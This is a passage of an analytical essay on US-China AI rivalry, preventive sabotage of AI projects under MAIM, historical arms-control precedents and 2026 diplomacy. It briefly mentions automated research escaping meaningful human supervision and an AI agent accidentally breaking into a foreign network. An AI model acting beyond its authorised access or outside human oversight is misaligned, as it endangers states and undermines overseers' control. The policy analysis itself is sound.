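A more worrying sign would be a capability gap that kept growing over several generations of models, especially on tests that developers had not seen. On CAISI's scale, for example, the American advantage in the odds of solving a task might rise from 12.5 times to 30 and then to 100. If the time between comparable improvements also kept shrinking, the cause would probably be recursive improvement. A single jump followed by steady progress, as in 2024, would be much weaker evidence of it.

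The lagging state might also take longer to match each new generation. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, offer an early test. If no Chinese model had matched them by July 2027, the lag would be longer than any in Epoch's record. Even then, a new method or a large supply of chips could reverse the lead. The clearest sign of a permanent lead would be that the lagging state kept falling further behind after obtaining the leader's methods and enough chips to use them.

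Some of the earliest evidence would come from inside the leading laboratories. Other governments would want to know how much AI systems sped up research, how much computing power those systems used, and how long companies kept their best models private. Public tests would show a change only later. In the accelerating example, suppose A used each model privately for three months before releasing it, while B released its own at once. At month 14, A's released models would be about three times as capable as B's, but the models A used in its own research would be 11 times as capable as B's.

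## Whether states falling behind would attack or sabotage first

The earliest signs of a runaway lead would appear inside the leading state's laboratories, so a rival would have to decide how to respond based on incomplete intelligence. It would probably start with spying and deniable sabotage. An open attack looks unlikely while the lead is only months and the leader has nuclear weapons. An attack would become more likely if the rival's government concluded that it was about to lose the power to defend itself and that force could still prevent this.

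### What would make an attack worthwhile

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, could lead to preventive war. Its framework, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well each way of preventing that shift would work, what drawbacks each would have, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as war.

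The expected shift gives China, the likely lagging member, little reason to attack today. It is about seven months behind, with no clear trend, so it still has room to catch up, and it may also hope to steal American models. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of strategic defeat approaching. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) describes AGI as a rising priority in Beijing, but not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. These views could change if automated research began to widen the gap. Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state to keep its lead.

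It is unclear how well an attack would work. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes AI computing as very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. Mazarr replies that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Both could be right, since an attacker might badly disrupt one large training project without stopping a whole country's AI research.

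The likely consequences are the strongest reason for restraint. The United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and because AI infrastructure is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, it might see an attack on a few data centres as the start of a larger one. These risks would seem smaller if the two countries were already at war. Delaney notes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would look less outlandish if fighting had broken out over Taiwan. Such a war would also settle the fourth variable, because China's leaders would no longer wonder whether conflict was coming.

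Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Judging by their variables, this may be because a state that already had AGI would know more about what the technology could do, and might expect its attack to succeed with less harm to itself. A lagging state would have to attack a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast.

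The leading member of a concert may be more dangerous than those falling behind. CNAS, an American think tank, advises the US government to rehearse when and how it might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. A Chinese official who read that advice could reasonably wonder whether catching up would provoke US intervention.

### A threat meant to prevent the race

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think sabotage is much more likely. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Each would threaten to disable the other's project, and each would hold back from seeking dominance because it expected the other to carry out the threat. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Patell and Guest place the paper at the high end of views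 on how likely preventive conflict is, and place Burdette and Demelash at the low end.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains how MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would disable a dangerous project before it succeeded. The threat could therefore work even if the victim never learned who had carried out the sabotage.

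States would escalate in steps. They would begin with espionage to learn what a rival was building, then move to covert sabotage, mostly through cyberattacks and deniable damage to equipment. If that failed, they could openly attack data centres and their power supplies. Delaney's list of steps extends to nuclear weapons, but he thinks China is much less likely to take the more extreme ones. The early steps would also serve as warnings and give both sides time to negotiate.

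Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well try. If success were worth ten times what the project cost, and failure lost only that money, a 10 per cent chance of escaping sabotage would be enough to break even. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would be useful even against a determined state. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn how aggressive it was. These effects would slow a bid for dominance, but a government willing to accept these burdens could still go ahead.

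Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States backs down, and a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not, which is the path most likely to end in a major war. These are one researcher's judgments, and the three estimates are not fully independent, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

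### Where the threat could fail

AI usually improves in small steps, with no event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the leading state could advance gradually and never give its rival a clear moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the threshold at a huge fleet of AI systems developing the next generation without human involvement. They add that a threat can deter even if its threshold is vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

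MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the scheme in its current form falls short of the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated threshold and a credible threat. The progress of automated research supports this criticism, because outsiders would struggle to tell when Claude had gone from leading a quarter of Anthropic's research to leading 90 per cent, or when human supervision had become a formality. A vague threshold does less harm when the act to be deterred is a cyberattack on a power grid, because everyone can see a blackout.

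Even a clear threshold would be little use if the rival could not see the leader cross it, which is the subject of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might put its computing underground or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres produce too much heat to hide easily, that most AI companies have poor security, and that fixing these weaknesses would slow a state down in the race. Their reply is convincing about whether a rival could find the data centres, but a satellite image does not show whether the chips inside are serving customers or running automated research.

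Such uncertainty could lead to attacks on harmless projects. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that the leader has begun a bid for dominance, and that the rival's spies would detect a bid 80 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without one. Only about 30 per cent of alarms would then be correct. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, but waiting for proof might leave it too late to stop a real bid.

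How long a state falling behind could wait before acting depends on the speed of progress. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years. In the accelerating example used earlier, A went from about five times B's capability to more than a hundred times in eight months. B would have time to sabotage A, but perhaps not to investigate, issue a warning and negotiate first. If progress were very slow, B could keep up and would lose much of its reason to attack.

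If the lagging state saw no way to stop the leader, it might rush to deploy an unsafe system. The Lowy Institute argues that a near-permanent advantage for the first state would make both sides race even if they knew the technology was dangerous, because each would fear defeat more. The fear that MAIM relies on could then cause the race it is meant to prevent.

The most serious objection to threatening sabotage is that it could escalate to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be more provocative still. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and if American leaders believed this, they would ignore the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that agreed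 thresholds and gradual steps would reduce them. They are right that states may consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. But a government that had publicly promised to attack would find it harder to back down when the evidence was doubtful.

### Attacks on nuclear weapons programmes

States have faced similar decisions about rivals' nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy believed that a Chinese bomb would upset world politics so badly that the United States could not accept it. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping China's programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also studied air strikes and covert sabotage. A State Department paper of April 1964 concluded that an attack would delay the programme by a few years at best, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance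 of power enough to justify the risks.

In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than attack the country without provocation. They would reconsider if war with China began for other reasons. Their planning did not delay China's first test, which took place on 16 October. American analysts had watched the programme for years and expected its plutonium work to produce a bomb first, but the bomb used enriched uranium.

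Israel attacked Iraq because Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Saddam Hussein would use Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, to make nuclear weapons. In 1979, saboteurs widely thought to be Israeli agents damaged parts in France that were meant for the reactor. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating.

Iraq never rebuilt the Osirak reactor after Israel's 1981 raid, and it still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later. Scholars disagree about how much of that delay the raid caused. Drawing on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear programme had lacked direction before the raid, and that the attack led Saddam to begin a determined secret effort to enrich uranium. Foreign governments did not learn the full extent of that effort until after the war. The raid removed the reactor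 that Israel feared but may have made an Iraqi bomb more likely.

Attacks on Iran began with covert sabotage. Around 2009 and 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which wanted to slow what they believed was a path to a bomb. Iran replaced the machines, and estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years.

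In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its scientists. Israel said Iran was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon, although American intelligence had judged in March that it was not building one. The United States then bombed three of the sites. An early American assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were in conflict again, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Data centres are already military targets, though Iran was not trying to stop a rival from developing superintelligence.

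### How far the comparison holds

In all these cases, the state that considered an attack already had nuclear weapons (almost certainly, in Israel's case) and wanted to stop a rival from getting them. The cases fit Burdette and Demelash's finding that states are more likely to attack to protect a monopoly, but they are weaker evidence about how a lagging state would treat a rival that was already ahead. Unlike today's two leading AI powers, none of the targets had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States still chose not to attack China.

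A short delay could also be worth more in AI. If A is seven months ahead of B, and sabotage stops A's research for six months while B's continues, A's lead falls to one month. In the accelerating example, such an attack at month 14 would reduce A's advantage from 11 times B's capability to about 1.6 times. But if A retaliated and also stopped B's research for six months, A would still be 11 times as capable when both restarted. B would gain only if it could protect its own data centres or persuade A to negotiate.

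Physical damage might not delay an AI project for as long. Iraq could not replace the reactor that Israel destroyed, but copies of an AI model and its developers' knowledge would survive the loss of a data centre. AI companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, and after an attack the government could move the surviving chips to its most important research. The attack might then badly hurt the economy while only slightly slowing the project that the attacker feared. Like Iraq, the victim might rebuild in secret, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

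### Sabotage as a means of enforcement

A concert needs a way to respond when a member breaks the agreed limits, and an AI concert with only two main members could not rely on a coalition. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage could serve instead. In their view, wary rivals would not accept a halt to development without a reliable way to detect and stop violations. The threat would also give each state a reason to let the other inspect its projects, and inspections could in time replace some spying.

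Mazarr proposes that states instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He and two colleagues warned that under MAIM each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Their fear is reasonable, because preparing for sabotage means breaking into a rival's systems in advance. A state that discovered the intrusion could not easily tell whether the intruder meant to enforce an agreement or cripple its AI industry.

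The two plans also need different kinds of data centres. Mazarr's hidden, hardened sites would make MAIM unworkable, because it depends on projects staying visible and vulnerable. For those who favour MAIM, Delaney suggests building data centres in remote places, away from critical infrastructure, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Remote sites would reduce the loss of life in an attack, but weaker security would make it easier to steal the models that give a leading state its advantage.

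A concert could probably survive a narrow right to sabotage, but not a general one. Its members would have to agree in advance which conduct justified sabotage, rely on shared inspections for evidence, and give the accused state time to stop. The Concert of Europe accepted limited force on similar terms when the other powers let French troops drive the Dutch out of Belgium, provided France then withdrew. But the target there was a weaker state, and four other powers could judge what France did. In a concert of two, the accuser would also carry out the punishment, against a state at least as strong as itself.

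The lagging member's threat of sabotage would also weaken as the lead grew. Better AI could help the leader protect its networks and find intruders, so sabotage would work best early, when the evidence of a breakout was still poor. The lagging member might therefore attack early because it expected to lose the ability to enforce the agreement later, which is another form of the commitment problem. Inspections would have to give it enough warning to act while sabotage could still work.

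An understanding between Washington and Beijing would also leave out Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal but a weak AI industry. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leader, because it cannot compete in AI by other means. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to offer Russia enough security and access to AI that it would prefer peace to a last attempt to stop them.

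## How leading states have treated rivals when they were ahead

A lagging state that considers an early attack is partly guessing how the leader will behave once nobody can stop it. Three American cases from the past century provide some evidence. The United States never attacked a weaker great power to preserve its lead, but it was much less willing to limit its own weapons. It accepted naval limits in 1922, when its lead would have cost more than Congress wanted to spend. In 1946 it offered to give up its atomic bombs, but only on terms that protected its advantage until the end of the process. In 2001 it announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it had signed when its rival was much stronger. All three cases concern one democracy, so they provide little evidence of how China would behave if it took the lead in AI.

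### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, enough to give the United States the world's most powerful fleet by the mid-1920s. Britain was deep in debt after the First World War and would have struggled to keep up. Japan was already spending nearly a third of its government budget on its navy. Yet in November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 capital ships, the largest class of warship, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. Half of the 30 American ships were still under construction.

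The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five powers agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years, and to limit any built after that to 35,000 tons each. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific.

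Hughes gave up less than he seemed to. Congress had lost enthusiasm for the 1916 programme, so he was partly trading ships the country might never have finished. The promise about bases was a bigger sacrifice, because without a strong base in the Philippines or Guam the American fleet would have had trouble fighting near Japan.

Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. If a fleet's fighting power rises with the square of its size, as many naval planners assumed, the American fleet would be about twice as strong as Japan's at 70 per cent and almost 2.8 times as strong at 60. American codebreakers learned from Japan's telegrams that its delegates had permission to settle for 60, so Hughes held firm. The Japanese navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted because he thought an open race against a much richer country would leave Japan even further behind.

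The competition then moved to weapons the treaty still allowed. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, and it did not restrict submarines or land-based aircraft. The United States and Japan each converted two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. Japan's two, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Limits on the size of AI training runs could fail in the same way if the competition moved to automated research.

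A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Many Japanese officers saw Japan's lower ratios as a humiliation, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted them. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, officers who opposed the treaties gained influence. Japan demanded equality, and in December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty.

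American building plans gave Japan another reason to leave the naval treaties. The United States had let its navy fall well below the treaty limits, so Japan's navy was relatively stronger than the agreed ratio implied. In March 1934 Congress authorised enough ships to reach the limits, which would have brought Japan back down to its agreed share. This resembles the commitment problem, since a weaker state left as it saw its position getting worse. But Japan's leaders had also become more aggressive, and they might have left anyway.

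Leaving the naval treaties did not help Japan for long. It began building battleships almost twice as heavy as the treaties had allowed, but in 1940 Congress authorised a 70 per cent expansion of the American navy. Japan could not keep up, as Kato had predicted.

The United States kept to the limits of the Washington Naval Treaty for 14 years, although it was rich enough to exceed them, and Japan, the weaker state, left first. This is good evidence that a leader can accept a cap, but the conditions were favourable. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch, so rivals would have had plenty of warning of a breakout. The United States also kept the money and industry that gave it its advantage while it held back. A leading AI state that paused could lose much of its lead as rivals copied its methods.

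### The atomic monopoly

American officials expected the atomic monopoly that began in 1945 to last longer than it did. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and no state could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed first, with inspections later, and insisted on keeping its veto.

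The American and Soviet plans for controlling atomic weapons each set out steps in an order that protected the government proposing them. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own work and admitted inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States gave them up, its scientists would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have lost its advantage before it could check whether anyone else was building a bomb. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, so he might have rejected any plan that stopped it.

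The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, went further than anything the United States has offered China on AI. But it asked the Soviet Union, then the weaker state, to take most of the early risk, so it is only limited evidence of restraint. The United States also withheld its methods from an ally when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs.

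Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic United States would not let any country outside its firm alliances have atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to make them if it started. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. President Harry Truman never adopted such a policy. When his navy secretary publicly called for a war to compel peace in August 1950, Truman rejected the idea within days.

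Moral objections were part of the reason. NSC-68, a major 1950 strategy paper by Truman's advisers, warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It also said an attack probably would not make the Soviet government surrender.

That doubt was well founded, because the arsenal was tiny. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. In April 1947 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that none was ready to use. Crews needed about two days to assemble one, and few aircraft could carry it. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

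The monopoly was also of limited use for making threats. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 even though he had no atomic bomb. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic weapons. He supplied the city by air instead of forcing a way through on the ground, and the blockade lasted almost a year.

It is hard to tell whether the United States chose not to dominate the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly or simply couldn't. The years after the monopoly are a better test, because by 1954 an American attack would have done far more damage than in 1949. The United States then had about 1,700 nuclear weapons, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union, which still had few reliable ways to strike American cities but could have devastated western Europe. President Dwight Eisenhower had privately asked whether the country might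 have a duty to start a war before the Soviet threat grew, but his government formally rejected preventive war at the end of 1954.

American restraint thus survived a large increase in the country's ability to harm its rival, which counts against the pessimistic view. But the United States held back only from starting a war. It kept building nuclear weapons while it was ahead, and after the Soviet test Truman approved work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Patell and Guest's narrow promise not to threaten a rival's survival fits this record better than a promise to slow down.

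### Leaving the missile treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which prohibited a nationwide defence against long-range missiles. Each country could protect two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they cut this to one site. The two countries were then roughly equal in nuclear strength. If one had built a large defence, the other could have added missiles to overwhelm it, so a race would have been expensive and would probably have made neither safer.

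By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia's economy was about 3 per cent the size of America's at market exchange rates. President George W. Bush could have stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and sought changes that allowed a small missile defence. By most accounts Russian officials were willing to permit more testing, but Bush did not want Russia to have a say over the American programme. On 13 December he announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later, after the required notice period.

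Bush justified the decision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by citing the danger of missiles from states such as North Korea and of terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The concern about missiles was real and predated his presidency. In 1999 Congress voted by large majorities to make it national policy to deploy missile defences as soon as the technology allowed. The United States might therefore have left even if Russia had been stronger, but Russia's weakness made leaving much less risky, since Russia could not afford a new arms race.

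Vladimir Putin called the American decision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia abandoned another treaty, START II, that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, though the two governments had already signed a new agreement to reduce their deployed weapons. Putin responded more strongly in 2018, when he presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past American defences and blamed the withdrawal for them. By then the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at a single site, and they had hit their targets in only about half their tests.

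A concert's members may underestimate the consequences of leaving. The benefits of leaving the treaty came soon, but the rival's response took 16 years, long after Bush had left office. A government that expected a permanent lead in AI would have even less reason to worry about such a distant response. The treaty's exit clause, like those in some AI proposals, also let the leading state drop its restraint without breaking its word.

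### What Washington and Beijing will discuss

The American lead in AI is less secure than the atomic monopoly seemed in 1946, since Chinese models are only months behind. In September 2026 the two governments began discussing AI as part of their wider economic negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

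On the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump said he would leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi nevertheless used the visit to call for safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). The summit produced an AI dialogue, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

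The incident channel could reduce one danger that a lagging state faces. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, Chinese officials might mistake it for sabotage, and a quick explanation could prevent them from retaliating. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant who spoke to VOA, considers unauthorised access of this kind a likely reason to use the channel. But each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

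Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The most specific result was an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent announced the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it. China's foreign ministry referred to keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz.

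Bessent's wording covers "major military actions", but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said which actions are major or how anyone would check compliance. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to approve each strike. The idea builds on a narrower agreement from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi said that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

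Back in Washington, Trump went further than he had in September. He announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

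The United States and China scheduled the second round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent had said only that he expected the governments to exchange good practice on testing. Developers in both countries could learn from such an exchange without having to delay or change anything.

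| Subject | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Serious AI incidents | Both governments agreed to set up a channel |
| Testing before release | The United States expects to exchange methods |
| Human control of military AI | Bessent announced an understanding, with no published terms |
| Duties on developers before release | Outside commentators have proposed it as a next topic |
| China's access to advanced chips | The United States sets its own rules, and China objects |
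| Sharing AI technology | Trump opposes it |
| Pace of development or size of AI systems | Neither government has announced plans to negotiate limits |

The two governments have chosen subjects on which both can gain without changing who is ahead. Trump's guardrails are so far only a promise to negotiate, though they might eventually cover more subjects.

The newest US commitments concern the country's own companies. On 3 December, officials met the firms that had signed a voluntary White House accord in September, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Better controls would make accidents less likely and could help the companies notice incidents that should be raised through the channel with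 China. But the milestones do not require the companies to report to a foreign government or to limit how capable their systems become.

### The chip rule

While diplomats prepared for the Shenzhen meeting, the United States made it harder for China to catch up. On 15 November, the Commerce Department released a new rule targeting remote access to GPUs. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

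American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A new rule requires a licence when a supplier knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them out in this way. It also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials fear buyers will pass chips on.

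This was a large change of policy. The department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm also sees signs of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security to release it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, heads the Treasury, so he also oversaw work on a rule to slow China's progress.

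Bessent argues that human control of military decisions has nothing to do with competition, and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying "We must stay ahead" and Trump as repeating that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI. A leader who sees the contest as winner-takes-all has little reason to accept a limit that might let the other side win.

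The United States still lets China buy some chips that it could withhold. Chinese buyers can get licences for Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than its best chip, though Bessent told CNBC that they have ordered few, according to AsiaOne. Trump said he wanted to sell only "older chips" and would accept selling none. He defended the sales by saying that China would otherwise make its own chips. This commercial reasoning gives China little assurance that sales would continue if American officials came to see them as a threat.

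Beijing had complained about American policy before the rule. A China Daily editorial of 12 November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports. China's foreign and commerce ministries then opposed the rule (Global Times, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute.

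Xi still gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero offered one explanation in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. She said Chinese officials blame the latest restrictions on divisions within the administration and see Trump as their best hope of stopping more. She advised Beijing not to reinstate its rare earth controls, because that would destroy the trade truce. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire later in November.

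These minerals give China a way to punish the United States that does not depend on AI. They could help a concert survive a growing lead in AI, because the leader would still need something from its rival. This leverage might not last, since Washington could find other suppliers, and using it would hurt China's own exporters. But for now the United States cannot ignore China's reaction the way it could largely ignore Russia's in 2001.

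### Talks without limits

The 2026 talks are weak evidence of restraint, because a government that planned to dominate China might also agree to an incident channel and human control of military decisions. The channel protects the United States from accidents and requires it to give up almost nothing. Human control could be a bigger concession, because machines may react faster than people, but American commanders have their own reasons to avoid a war started by a software error.

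Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese official sees a 50 per cent chance that the United States would hold back after gaining a much larger lead. If a restrained American government would open such talks 90 per cent of the time and an ambitious one 80 per cent, the talks should raise the official's estimate only to 53 per cent. Suppose also that a restrained government would adopt the chip rule 60 per cent of the time, perhaps to gain time for safety work, and an ambitious one 90 per cent. Together, the talks and the rule should lower the estimate to 43 per cent.

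Accepting a real limit would be much stronger evidence of restraint, even if restrained governments often refused one. If a restrained government would accept a cap on its computing power half the time and an ambitious one only 5 per cent of the time, seeing the United States accept a cap would raise China's estimate of the probability of US restraint from 50 to 91 per cent. China might still worry that the United States would leave the agreement later, as it did in 2001 when it announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

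The talks may also teach officials how the other side sees the dangers of AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risk was the most realistic first goal. Talks can also prepare rivals to agree on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

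The older cases suggest why a limit on AI would be difficult now. Kato accepted an unequal ratio because he expected Japan to do worse in a race, and Congress did not want to pay for one. In 1972 neither superpower expected missile defences to let it win. By contrast, the United States and China both still see something to gain from competing in AI. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Under a freeze, China would therefore have to accept second place while it still hoped for first, and the United States would have to stop when Trump believes the winner will take everything. McGuire thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

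Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The main business left for that meeting is tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), expects the two governments to settle farm trade more easily than AI or chips.
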